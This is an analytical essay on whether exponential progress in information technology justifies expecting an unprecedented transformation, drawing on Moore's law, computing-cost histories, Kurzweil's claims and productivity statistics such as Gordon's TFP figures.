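# Does the Rapid Progress of Information Technology Justify Expecting an Unprecedented Transformation?

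## The argument and its steps

Information technology stores, moves and processes information. It includes chips, networks, software and, most recently, artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Its measured performance has multiplied many times over in recent decades, and many engineers, investors and writers infer from this that an unprecedented change in human life is coming. People have made versions of this argument for more than a century. Leaders of AI companies repeat it today, while some economists and historians of technology think it proves much less than it appears to.

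The inference runs through four claims, and a person can accept some of them and reject the rest:

1. Information technology has improved at an exponential rate or faster.
2. This improvement makes recent decades unusual overall, compared with earlier periods.
3. The trend will continue.
4. Its continuation will transform the rest of life.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, find a similar chain in the writing of Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind. In his version, exponential growth in hardware points to exponential growth in technology as a whole, this wider pattern continues indefinitely, and runaway growth follows. The list above includes the comparison between eras as a separate step because going directly from hardware to all technology, as his version does, requires evidence. Chips may have improved rapidly in an otherwise ordinary period.

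Data can in principle settle how fast computing has improved and whether recent decades stand out, but whether the progress will continue and bring a transformation are questions about the future. American car production shows how poor a guide past growth can be. According to *Technology Feels Like It's Accelerating*, an article from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, American factories built 4,192 motor vehicles in 1900 and 3.6 million in 1923. That is an 859-fold rise, or one doubling every 2.4 years, not far from the 18 to 24 months that the article gives for computing power under Moore's law. An observer in 1923 could have accepted these figures and agreed that the period was remarkable, and still have been badly wrong to project the same growth forward. Another 23 years at that pace would have brought production to about 3 billion vehicles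 a year in 1946, more than one for every person then alive.

Continued progress in information technology would not by itself bring about a transformation. ITIF points out that a computer that is twice as fast is not twice as valuable, because it mostly does what the old one did. Someone can therefore expect chips to keep doubling in speed and nursing, house-building and the courts to go on much as before.

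Uncertainty about each step lowers confidence in the conclusion. To illustrate, a person might be certain of both claims about the past, give the trend a 70 percent chance of continuing, and give a transformation a 40 percent chance if it does. For that person, the argument supports a transformation with a probability of 0.7 × 0.4, or 28 percent. A transformation might also happen for reasons unrelated to the trend, so a weak step leaves the conclusion unsupported but does not show that it is false.

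Fisher and Severini distinguish writers who hold that a technological transformation is inevitable from those who hold only that it is likely. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge took the stronger view in 1983, when he called the technical route to the transformation unpredictable and "not important". The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the weaker view in 2009. He thought the transformation would require present trends to continue and machine intelligence far beyond the human level to be feasible, and he considered both conditions likely but neither guaranteed. Reasonable doubt about any step in the argument defeats the claim of inevitability. The weaker claim can survive such doubts, depending on how large they are.

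### Rates, ceilings and productivity

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per period. A quantity that starts at 100 and grows by 7.2 percent a year reaches 107.2 after one year, 114.9 after two and about 200 after ten. The first year adds 7.2 units and the eleventh adds 14.4. The amount added rises every year even though the percentage stays the same. This is one reason why people who live through steady exponential growth say that things are speeding up.

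The doubling time is the number of periods a quantity takes to double. For a growth rate *g* it equals ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*), and dividing 70 by the percentage gives a fair approximation when growth is slow. The doubling time is ten years at 7.2 percent annual growth and two years at 41 percent. The historian Henry Adams used the idea in *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography. He started with the 30,000 horsepower of a 1905 ocean steamer, halved it for each of the seven decades back to 1835, and arrived at 234 horsepower, which he thought accurate enough for his purposes.

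A growth rate can be high without rising. Suppose one quantity doubles every two years, while another takes 40 years to double the first time, 20 the second, 10 the third, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. The first quantity grows faster for more than seventy years. But the second would double infinitely many times by year 80, because 40 + 20 + 10 + 5 + … adds up to 80. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. Growth with a shrinking doubling time is called superexponential. Exponential growth, which has a constant doubling time, never reaches a singularity, however fast it is.

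The distinction matters for the words "or faster" in the claim about computing, and for claims about the economy too. *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, a blog essay that sets out a recent version of the whole argument, describes the growth of world output over two millennia as "hyper-exponential", meaning that the percentage growth rate has itself risen. A reader commented that on a logarithmic scale, where constant percentage growth makes a straight line, the same data look like several straight pieces joined together, with a single piece since 1950. In the reader's version, output would still pass any level eventually, but there is no reason to expect that by 2050.

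An S-curve starts out nearly exponential, passes an inflection point and levels off at a ceiling. If 1 percent of households own a device and the ratio of owners to non-owners doubles each year, ownership runs 1, 2.0, 3.9, 7.5, 13.9 and 24.4 percent over the first five years. The early figures are so close to doubling that they hardly distinguish the S-curve from an exponential. Ownership passes 50 percent in year seven and reaches 91 percent in year ten, when true doubling would have given an impossible 1,024 percent.

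Someone who knows that a ceiling exists may still not know where it is. The forecaster Theodore Modis, who says he has probably fitted more S-curves than anyone in history, projected in 2005 that internet use would settle at around 72 percent. Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92 percent and rising, though they add that Modis offered his number as a notional one.

The last of these terms, total factor productivity (TFP), is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Economists usually measure technical progress across an economy by TFP growth. Suppose that in one year capital grows by 3 percent and labour by 1.5 percent, and that capital earns a third of national income and labour two thirds. Combined inputs then grow by ⅓ × 3 + ⅔ × 1.5 = 2 percent. If output grows by 3 percent, the remaining 1 percent, which the added machines and hours do not account for, is TFP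 growth. Because TFP growth is a residual, it includes any errors in measuring output or inputs. Unlike chip speed, it covers the whole economy, so it is a natural test of whether progress in computing has spread.

### What counts as a transformation

The last of the four claims depends on what "transform" means. If it means that many new products will appear and some occupations will shrink, a few more years of improving computers will probably be enough, and hardly anyone disagrees. But that is a weak conclusion. The historian of technology David Edgerton wrote in a magazine article, *Ever accelerating hype* (1997), that predicting continued change "is hardly bold, or original".

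An unprecedented transformation, in the demanding sense that makes the argument interesting, is a change in the pace of economic growth and in ways of living as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The economist Robin Hanson estimates that the world economy doubled about every 900 years in the farming era and doubles about every fifteen years in the industrial era, so annual growth rose from under 0.1 percent to nearly 5 percent. If growth sped up again by a factor of six, a tenth of that earlier sixtyfold increase, world output would double every two and a half years.

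Some upheavals, such as postwar Europe's, go well beyond new gadgets but fall short of a new growth era, and people who live through them may well call them revolutionary. By Edgerton's figures, farming lost about 1.3 million jobs in France, 1.4 million in Germany and 2.8 million in Italy between 1954 and 1966, and most of those shifts meant a move from the country to the city. The six Common Market countries drew 75 percent of their energy from coal in 1950 and 31 percent in 1967. Edgerton adds that growth was higher in the 1950s and 1960s than during the industrial revolution. This is compatible with the demanding definition. The industrial revolution counts as a revolution under that definition because it separates an age in which output took centuries to double from one in which it doubles well within a lifetime, and that change took generations to complete.

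If an advocate cites smartphones as evidence of transformation and then concludes that a change on the scale of the industrial revolution is coming, they are using "transformation" in two different senses. To support the stronger conclusion, the argument needs a reason why most of the economy would speed up, including the parts that computers have so far affected little.

*Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* gives a reason to expect an unprecedented transformation. Earlier inventions suited only some uses, so people whose jobs disappeared moved to work that no machine could do. AI may eventually adapt itself to any task, and might then retrain faster than people can. The writer expects that AI, together with better materials and manufacturing and robots that match human physical skill, will bring a larger change than agriculture or the industrial revolution did, comparable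 only to the rise of *Homo sapiens*. He is cautious about the near term. He says that some readers take him for an AI sceptic, and he allows up to fifty years for the change.

That reasoning meets the demanding definition, but it now depends on how general AI becomes. Faster chips are one way to make AI more general, and a chart of chip performance is only indirect evidence about generality.

### A belief with a long history

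Henry Adams spent much of 1900 at the Great Exposition in Paris, where the physicist Samuel Langley showed him the hall of dynamos, machines that generated electric current. In *The Dynamo and the Virgin* (1900), another chapter of his autobiography, Adams says he came to feel the forty-foot machines as a moral force, much as early Christians had felt the Cross. He wrote that he ended up with "his historical neck broken by the sudden irruption of forces totally new".

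In 1904, Henry Adams tried to quantify the change that had shocked him four years earlier. In *A Law of Acceleration*, he estimated that the world's coal output had doubled roughly every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He had no such data for earlier centuries, so he assumed a doubling period of fifty years, or twenty-five, since the figure "matters little until the acceleration itself is admitted". From this he inferred that every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power. By 1909, as Fisher and Severini recount, he expected the rate of progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. But he had also remarked in the 1904 chapter that if the human mind grew like a vegetable, it would have to reach its limits.

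The Chicago architect Daniel Burnham told a town planning conference in London in 1910 that the pace of development had "immensely accelerated" and that the next two generations would get results "that would stagger us". His *Plan of Chicago* had appeared the year before, when the city had about two million people. According to the Encyclopedia of Chicago's *The City the Planners Saw*, the plan cited a projection by the engineer Bion Arnold that the city would have 13.25 million residents by 1952 if future conditions averaged "exactly as in the past". Chicago's population peaked around then at roughly 3.6 million.

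The word "singularity" entered the subject through two mathematicians, Ulam and John von Neumann. In the draft of a memoir of von Neumann, published in 1958, Ulam (1957) recalled a conversation about ever faster technical progress and changes in how people live. He wrote that these gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs as we know them could not go on. Neither man offered a calculation. On the next page, Ulam remarks that von Neumann used his enormous knowledge of history to extend the past into the future by "a sort of analytic prolongation". Most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War were good, but he also thought a fresh calamity was extremely likely almost immediately afterwards, and it did not happen. When von Neumann himself wrote about the "accelerating industrial revolution", in Fortune's *Can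 We Survive Technology*, his concern was that industrial growth was reaching a limit, because the world was running out of the geographical and political room that had kept it safe.

In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil made the most famous estimate of how much progress to expect. Based on what he called the law of accelerating returns, he predicted that the 21st century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. He reached this number by assuming that the pace doubles every decade. Ten decades at 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 times the starting pace add up to 20,460 years.

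Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in June 2025 that "the takeoff has commenced", and in July 2026 he said that "we are now in the singularity". He also called the transition part of "one crazy exponential" with no single tipping point. The last two remarks conflict mathematically, since an exponential has no singularity, but as a report of how the moment feels inside a leading laboratory they resemble what Adams felt among the dynamos.

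That resemblance weakens the feeling as evidence. ITIF prints a 1970 passage by the futurist Alvin Toffler, which calls the changes then under way "bigger, deeper, and more important than the industrial revolution", next to a 2014 passage by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT, and the two are hard to date by their tone. If people have this feeling in nearly every period, having it now is little evidence about the present one. Suppose that observers report it in nine out of ten periods when change really is speeding up and in eight out of ten when it is not. Someone who starts at 50 percent confidence that change is speeding up should move to only about 53 percent after hearing such a report.

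ITIF has two explanations for the habit. It says that announcing a break with the past wins attention, and that people notice the few things that change quickly while overlooking the many that barely change. Both explanations are plausible, but they explain why someone might believe in acceleration whether or not it was happening, so they cannot show that it isn't happening.

If coal output did double every decade from 1840 to 1900, later claims of similar growth in other things don't count against that measurement. Under steady exponential growth, the recurring belief would even be partly true. With a ten-year doubling time, each thirty-year generation sees eight times as much added as the generation before it. Each would be right to say that it had seen more change than any predecessor, but wrong to conclude that the percentage rate had gone up. Adams went wrong when he guessed that his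 ratio held in earlier periods and took it on faith that it would continue, but those errors don't discredit the coal figures.

Edgerton is impatient with the cliché that change is faster than ever, but he says the idea's age does not make it wrong. He looked for measurements and found that the world economy had grown considerably more slowly in 1973–92 than in 1950–73. He concluded that nobody had proved the claim. His growth figures stop in 1992, before most people had heard of the internet, so using the argument today requires newer measurements.

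## How fast information technology has improved

Information technology has plainly improved very fast, and this first claim in the argument is also the best documented. Engineers have timed computers and recorded their prices since the 1940s, and economists have extended the record back to when people calculated with pencil and paper. Whether progress has been exponential, or faster than exponential, depends on the period and the measure.

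### Moore's law

An integrated circuit, or chip, puts many electronic components on one piece of silicon. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, explained that adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and packaging over more parts, but past a certain point so many chips are faulty that the cost per component rises again. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. Moore observed that this number had roughly doubled every year, a pattern now called Moore's law, and expected it to keep doubling for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he based this projection on five data points.

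Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, broke the growth down by source in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore 1975). Annual doubling since 1959 amounted to a rise of about 65,000-fold. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, or 640 together. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called "circuit and device cleverness", such as giving less of the surface to wiring and insulation. He thought that chips could keep getting larger and lines finer, but that cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four. He therefore expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by 1980. He based this forecast on the sources of the growth, as the shape of the curve up to 1975 gave no sign of the change.

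Many later writers give the doubling time as 18 months. Moore denied ever saying this, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law proposed*, which puts the actual pace over forty years at about 24 months. Over twenty years, doubling every 24 months gives a thousandfold increase, while doubling every 18 months gives a ten-thousandfold increase. Mollick (2006) cites a description of Moore's law as "the only stable ruler" that companies can rely on, and finds such praise odd given the law's actual record.

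### The end of Dennard scaling

Moore's law describes the number of components on a chip, and adding components does not by itself make a chip faster. For several decades, though, chips did get faster as well, because smaller transistors switched more quickly and used less power. Engineers call this relationship Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM. Suppose a manufacturer shrinks every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 times its old length and lowers the voltage in proportion. About twice as many transistors then fit in the same area, since 0.7 × 0.7 is roughly a half. Each can switch about 40 percent faster while using half as much power, so the new chip gives off no more heat than the old one. Real chips fell somewhat short of this ideal. The National Academies note that supply voltages stayed at 5 volts through the late 1980s and early 1990s, and that power densities rose.

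*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) dates the end of Dennard scaling to around 2004. Transistors leak current when the voltage is too low, so manufacturers could no longer lower it much. Packing in more transistors and running them faster now meant more heat. By the time of the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), designers were starting from a power budget and looking for the best performance within it. The budget for a phone was a few watts, because a hotter phone would be uncomfortable to hold.

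Growth in clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes per second, slowed first. In his 2005 blog post *The singularity and the knife-edge*, the economist John Quiggin wrote that he saw no sign of a noticeable slowdown. A reader replied that Intel's fastest processor was almost a year old and only 26 percent faster than one from two years before it. Both had a point. Rieber's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* shows that transistor counts kept rising exponentially after 2004, because manufacturers began to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. Extra cores speed up work that a program can split into parallel parts, but they do little for a job in which each step has to wait for the one before.

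Energy efficiency kept improving, but less quickly. The energy researcher Koomey reports in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* that computations per unit of energy had doubled every 1.6 years since the start of the computer age. For the years after 2000 alone, he found a doubling time of 2.6 years at peak output. The first rate gives a 76-fold gain in a decade and the second a 14-fold gain. *Evolution of computing energy efficiency* (Prieto, Prieto and Escobar, 2024) found that the efficiency of high-performance computers doubled every 2.29 years from 2008 to 2023, and their performance every 1.85 years. If the same machines set both records, their power consumption must have doubled about every ten years.

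### The cost of a computation since 1850

Most buyers care less about transistors than about how much computing they get for their money, and the record of that is much longer. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, gathered price and performance data on 253 devices, going back to the abacus and the mechanical calculator. He defined one unit of computing power as that of a person with pencil and paper who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds.

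Nordhaus's index of computing power has to use different tests for different periods because the work machines do has changed. It rates early calculators by how fast they add, mid-century computers by formulas that also include memory and word length, and modern computers by benchmarks that include image recognition and chess. Small errors in linking these tests could add up over 150 years, so Nordhaus checked the index by having a 1.7 GHz Dell computer perform a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. By this direct test, the computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person, compared with 410 billion times on the index, a small difference on this scale.

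By 2006 a dollar bought about 7 trillion times as much computation as in 1850, after inflation. Nearly all of that gain came after the Second World War. Before it, Nordhaus thinks, computing improved at about the same pace as the rest of the economy. His statistical test puts the break at 1944, though it cannot separate that year from its neighbours with much confidence. Converting his estimated rates into halving times gives the following:

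| Period | Time for the cost of a computation to halve |
|---|---|
| 1850–1945 | more than a century |
| 1945–1955 | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 years |

Computing costs were therefore falling quickly twenty years before Moore wrote his article, on machines that contained no chips. But the rate varied widely. Someone looking at these estimates in 1985 would have seen the halving time lengthen in every decade since the war, and might well have concluded that the trend was running out. But costs fell faster over the next decade than in any other in the series. Nordhaus could not explain the earlier slowdown.

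### Testing for a constant rate

*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) directly tested whether information technology has improved exponentially. It used a database published by Koh and Magee in 2006, which has six series: the amount of information a device stores per unit of volume, the amount a cable carries per second, the number of calculations a machine does per second, and a version of each that takes cost into account. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century. Storage runs from punched cards to magnetic and optical disks, and calculation from mechanical calculators to supercomputers. The analysis included only devices that outperformed all earlier ones.

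Koh and Magee had fitted straight lines on a logarithmic scale. Nagy and colleagues relaxed two of the assumptions behind that method. They allowed for the fact that devices close together in time tend to lie on the same side of the trend, which makes them weaker evidence than the same number of independent points. They also let the line bend, using the formula

y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

Here *y* is performance, *t* is the year, α and β set the starting level and the slope, and λ sets how much the curve bends. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. If λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks each year by about 0.69 times the size of λ. With λ at −0.1, for example, a technology that doubled in ten years at first would double in about three years a century later. Its doubling time would reach zero 144 years after the start, and its performance would be infinite.

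The estimate of λ was negative and statistically significant in all six series, so Nagy and colleagues rejected constant exponential growth for each. Over the long run, information technology has improved superexponentially.

They were much less sure what kind of superexponential growth it was. They also tried a curve made of two exponentials joined at a break, and a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. All three fit the past too closely for the data to show which was best, but they diverge quickly after the last data point. The bending curve reaches infinity on a definite date, which is physically impossible, so growth would have to depart from the curve before then. The estimated dates were also too uncertain to be useful. The double exponential never reaches infinity. If the two joined exponentials are right, the growth rate rose once and has been constant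 since, so a forecaster today would have no acceleration to project.

The break Nordhaus found in the 1940s supports the last of these readings for computation. Nagy and colleagues distrust that reading as a basis for forecasting, because anyone who allows two trends has no good reason to rule out a third, and because curves chosen for their fit to past data may predict badly. The database dates from 2006, so it could cover at most the very beginning of the period after Dennard scaling ended. Their result is therefore strong evidence of acceleration between the nineteenth century and about 2000, but it provides almost no evidence about the years since.

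### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil attributes such acceleration to what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He proposed it in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and developed it in the 2001 essay that contains his 20,000-year estimate. His argument starts from the feedback that occurs when people use each generation of tools to make the next, as when engineers design new chips on computers that contain the old ones.

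Kurzweil's model has two main quantities: *V*, computing power per unit of cost, and *W*, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Suppose that computing power is proportional to knowledge, so that *V* = *aW*, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power, so that d*W*/d*t* = *bV*. Then d*W*/d*t* = *abW*, and both knowledge and computing power grow at a constant percentage rate. To make that rate increase, Kurzweil adds *N*, spending on computation. If more spending speeds up learning, then d*W*/d*t* = *bNV* and the percentage growth rate becomes *abN*. If spending grows exponentially, so does that growth rate, and the result is the double exponential that Nagy and colleagues tested. It fitted slightly worse than their own curve in four of the six series, but the margins were too small to be evidence against it.

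The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends on the assumptions. In the first equation, each additional unit of knowledge adds the same amount of computing power, however much is already known. If improvements get harder to find, the feedback weakens, and chipmakers have needed more and more researchers to keep Moore's law going. The acceleration also requires spending to keep growing exponentially, which can continue only until spending takes up a large part of the economy.

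Kurzweil accepts that every technology has limits, but argues that when one approaches a barrier, people invent another that gets past it. *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), a post on an investor's blog, similarly describes each technology as following an S-curve while the long-term trend across all of them continues. If this is right, the physical limits of silicon transistors are no reason to doubt that computing will keep improving.

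There is considerable historical support for this. In Nordhaus's data, relays date from 1939 to 1944, vacuum tubes from 1942 to 1961, transistors from 1956 to 1979 and microprocessors from 1971 on. Each technology was in use before its predecessor disappeared, and costs fell rapidly throughout. But new technologies did not keep progress at a constant rate, since costs fell only slowly when mechanical and electromechanical calculators replaced older methods. The blog post also claims that the world wars made no meaningful difference to the long-term trajectory. That is hard to reconcile with Nordhaus's data, in which the major shift from slow to rapid cost declines comes in the middle of the Second World War.

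The latest successor is the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Manufacturers designed it for video, but since about 2010 researchers have increasingly used it for machine learning. Coyle and Hampton's estimates imply that the cost of computation on ordinary central processors (CPUs) fell by about 36 percent a year in 2000–2005, 19 percent in 2005–2015 and 3 percent in 2015–2022. On GPUs it fell by 28 percent a year from 2006 to 2015 and 17 percent a year after that. Much as Kurzweil would have predicted, a new kind of chip kept costs falling as progress on the old one slowed, but they fell more slowly than they had on CPUs in 2000–2005.

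Kurzweil has also made the broader claim that "every aspect of information and information technology is growing at an exponential pace". Rieber lists exceptions. For twenty years, makers of DRAM, the main working memory of computers, quadrupled the capacity of their chips every three years, but between 2006 and 2010 they doubled it only once. Hard-drive storage got exponentially cheaper for about thirty years, until floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011. Prices rose, then stayed fairly flat for some time.

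Some of this dispute is about what "exponential" means. When the researcher Ilkka Tuomi questioned whether trends in computing were exponential, Kurzweil answered that Tuomi would have to deny that two computers existed: the slow, multimillion-dollar one Kurzweil had used at MIT in 1967 and the far faster $2,000 one he had bought since. But Tuomi had doubted that growth kept to a constant percentage rate, and had not denied that either computer existed. Comparing the two shows that growth was large, but not that its rate was constant.

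### The chart of milestones

Kurzweil extends his law from computers to the whole history of life. In a well-known chart, he plots milestones such as the first cells, the first stone tools and the printing press. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone occurred, and the vertical axis shows the time from that milestone to the next, both on logarithmic scales. The points lie close to a straight line that slopes down towards today, as if major breakthroughs were arriving at ever shorter intervals.

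The S-curve forecaster Theodore Modis and others object that the result depends on which events the compiler picks. In the discussion under Quiggin's post, one reader recalled a graph that set the creation of the solar system beside the wheel and democracy, and called it a parochial view of the universe. Such events can't be measured in a common unit, so the compiler has to judge which ones belong on the list.

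A historian who remembers recent centuries in more detail than distant ones could produce this pattern. Suppose the historian chooses events from 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago. The gaps between them are 500, 250 and 125 years, which form a straight line on Kurzweil's axes. A scholar with the same habit in the year 1500 would have drawn the same line, converging on 1500.

Kurzweil replied by plotting fifteen lists that other people had compiled, including ones from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and they showed much the same trend. This is a fair answer to the suspicion that he chose events to suit his theory, but it does little to address the problem of memory, because all fifteen compilers lived at about the same time. The cost of a computation is much better evidence of acceleration, since it can be measured without judging which events mattered more.

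### What has happened since the mid-2000s

The fastest rates of improvement in computer hardware belong to the past. The main series, as doubling times, run as follows:

| Measure | Earlier doubling time | Later doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Components per chip | 1 year (to 1975) | about 2 years |
| Computation per dollar, CPUs | 1.5 years (2000–2005) | 3.4 years (2005–2015), then 21 years (2015–2022) |
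| Computation per dollar, GPUs | 2.1 years (2006–2015) | 3.7 years (2015–2022) |
| Computation per unit of energy | 1.6 years (long-run average) | 2.3 years (2008–2023) |
| Performance of leading supercomputers | 1.1 years (1993–2006) | 1.9 years (2008–2023) |

The supercomputer and energy rows each combine two studies that used different machines, so only the direction of the change is reliable. In Coyle and Hampton's estimates, computing costs fell roughly half as fast after 2005 as before, even with GPUs included. This contradicts their abstract, where they write that the decline slowed after the mid-2010s "but not earlier".

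This slower growth is still remarkable by the standards of most industries. The price of computation on GPUs fell 17 percent a year from 2015 to 2022, and at that rate it would fall to about a hundredth of its original level in 25 years. The price data end in 2022, so they don't cover the effect of the recent AI boom on the cost of computing.

The amount of computing used in AI followed a different course from the price of computing. Coyle and Hampton report that the computation needed to train leading AI systems was rising at an accelerating pace. Developers can train a bigger system by waiting for cheaper chips or by buying more of them, so a rise due to larger budgets is weak evidence of progress in hardware. Test results for AI systems can also improve quickly while chips improve slowly, because spending and better algorithms raise them too. One such measure is the time horizon, which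 the research organisation METR uses to track the length of task that a model can complete.

A single set of processors shows most clearly how much the choice of measure matters. Coyle and Hampton use scores from SPEC, an industry body whose tests run real programs. A "speed" score measures how quickly a computer finishes one task, and a "rate" score measures how many tasks it finishes in a given time. Moore's law, at one doubling every two years, implies about eleven times as many transistors per chip in 2022 as in 2015. Over those seven years, the cost of computation fell by 11 percent a year on the rate test for whole-number arithmetic but rose by 15 percent a year on the speed test for decimal arithmetic. The rise may partly reflect strong demand for chips suited to AI and, after 2020, the pandemic shortages. The rest of the difference comes largely from extra cores, which let a machine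 run more tasks at once without finishing each one much sooner.

Including GPUs also requires an assumption about how quickly users moved to them from CPUs. Nobody had good data on this, so Coyle and Hampton tried several assumptions. The overall cost of computing had fallen by about 4 percent a year since 2015 if GPUs made up 5 percent of computing by 2022, and by 17 percent a year if they made up half.

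The price of a whole computer fell more slowly than the price of computing power. By Nordhaus's figures, a Pentium 4 processor cost $218 in late 2005, while the Dell desktop containing it cost $809. The other $591 paid for the case, drives, software, assembly and so on, which were not getting cheaper nearly as fast. In official statistics, the real price of computers and peripherals fell by about 18 percent a year between 1990 and 2004. Nordhaus's price for computing power alone fell by 58 percent a year from 1990 to 2002. Both rates are logarithmic.

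## Whether recent decades stand out in productivity and daily life

Computing has improved since the 1940s at a pace unprecedented in earlier records. The argument's second, broader claim is that recent decades are unusual overall. Economists have tested this claim with productivity statistics, and essayists have tested it by comparing how people lived at different dates. Most of the long-run data cover the United States, which was the technological leader for most of the period.

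### Gordon's special century

The economist Robert Gordon makes the best-known case against the claim in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). His estimates of American TFP growth are roughly as follows:

| Period | TFP growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1890–1920 | 0.5% |
| 1920–1970 | 1.9% |
| 1970–1994 | 0.6% |
| 1994–2004 | 1.0% |
| 2004–2014 | 0.4% |

TFP doubles in 37 years at its 1920–1970 growth rate, but takes more than a century at its 1970–1994 rate. If progress in computing determined how fast the economy grew, the order should be nearly the reverse, because computing costs began to fall quickly only in the mid-1940s, when the best half-century for productivity was already half over.

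Gordon argues that the century from 1870 to 1970 changed life more than any other, and that much of the change, such as connecting houses to running water, could happen only once. In 1870 a typical American house had no utility connections, so people carried in water and fuel and carried out ash and waste. Gordon cites a calculation from the 1880s that a North Carolina housewife walked 148 miles a year fetching more than 35 tons of water. By 1940 most city houses had running water, sewers and electricity, and often gas and a telephone.

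The low figure for 1890–1920 seems to count against his view, since those years fall inside his special century. He answers that the electric light and the petrol engine date from around 1880 but reached most households and factories only after 1920. He also thinks that official statistics missed much of the early gain. The American consumer price index, for instance, left out cars until 1935, when the Model T was already out of production.

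Alexander Field, an economic historian, argues that American productivity grew fastest between 1929 and 1941, the last year before full mobilisation for war. In *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* (2003), he found that TFP in the private nonfarm economy grew by about 2.3 percent a year over that period, compared with 2.0 percent in the 1920s and 1.9 percent in 1948–1973. By 1941 American businesses were producing about a third more than in 1929 with hardly any more labour or capital. Field credits industrial research laboratories and the new road network, which let trucks take over short hauls from the railways. Gordon's decade-by-decade figures peak in the 1940s, and he gives more of the credit to war production, but both peaks came before any business owned an electronic computer.

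In 1938, in the middle of the record run that Field found, the economist Alvin Hansen told his colleagues that America faced lasting stagnation, partly because it lacked great new industries. High unemployment gave him little chance of noticing how fast efficiency was rising. People who feel today that nothing important is being invented could be making the same mistake.

### The Solow paradox

American companies bought computers in large numbers in the 1970s and 1980s, but productivity growth stayed low. The economist Robert Solow wrote in a 1987 book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." This mismatch is known as the Solow paradox.

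Growth in labour productivity, or output per hour of work, then picked up. During the 1995–2004 boom it was roughly double the rate of the 2010s, which Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, puts at about 1.5 percent a year. Federal Reserve economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel estimated in 2000 that making and using information technology accounted for around two thirds of the speed-up in the late 1990s. Fortune (2026) therefore calls the earlier lull "just a lag" and suggests that AI may be in a similar lag now.

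That explains only the start of the boom, while Gordon also explains its end. In his account, businesses made a one-time switch in those years from paper, filing cabinets and typed letters to networked computers, email and web pages. Shops brought in barcode scanners, and airlines moved check-in to screens. By about 2004 most had finished, and office workers' equipment and routines have changed much less since then. TFP growth fell to 0.4 percent a year, lower than the rate that had puzzled Solow.

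The one productivity revival of the computer age came within the two decades, 1985 to 2005, when computing costs were dropping fastest. This is some evidence that faster progress in computing raises growth across the economy. But it is a single episode, the financial crisis of 2008 makes its end hard to interpret, and even at its height TFP grew at little more than half the average rate of 1920–1970.

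### Moving a person from 1910 to 1960, and from 1960 to 2010

TFP is an abstraction, and someone might reasonably care more about how people live. The essayist deBoer, in *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe*, part of a dispute with the blogger Scott Alexander over how likely it is that we live in extraordinary times, imagines an American of the 1910s arriving in 1960 and an American of 1960 arriving in 2010. His figures are:

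| | 1910s | 1960 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor plumbing | very likely none | almost all homes | almost all homes |
| Electricity at home | almost certainly none | vast majority | almost all homes |
| Households with a telephone | 10% | 90% | nearly all |
| Households with a car | horse and cart for short trips | over 80% | 90% |
| Deaths in first year, per 1,000 births | about 150 | 26 | 6 |
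| Life expectancy, men | 45–50 | over 65 | about 76 |
| Life expectancy, women | 50–55 | about 73 | 81 |

The first traveller finds flush toilets, refrigerators, antibiotics and television, while the second finds much the same house with better versions of the same equipment. DeBoer concludes that life changed far more in the first half-century than in the second, even though computing "has proceeded at a remarkable pace."

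Some of his details make 1960 look more advanced than it was. The census that year found that about one home in six lacked complete plumbing. He includes the interstate highways among the advances of 1960, although Congress funded them only in 1956 and most were still unbuilt. He also describes heart bypass surgery as available to ordinary patients in 1960, the year surgeons first performed it. Correcting these points moves some of the gains into the second period, but not enough to change the overall picture.

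Ceiling effects are a more serious problem, as deBoer himself points out. Once nearly every home has electricity, the share can hardly rise, however much innovation follows, and deaths cannot fall below zero. By his figures, infant mortality dropped by 124 per 1,000 births in the first period and by only 20 in the second, but the annual percentage decline was nearly as fast, at 2.9 percent compared with 3.4 percent. The gap between those rates may be even smaller. Official figures begin in 1915, when about 100 of every 1,000 infants died in the mostly northeastern states that kept records. From then until 1960, infant mortality also fell by about 2.9 percent a year.

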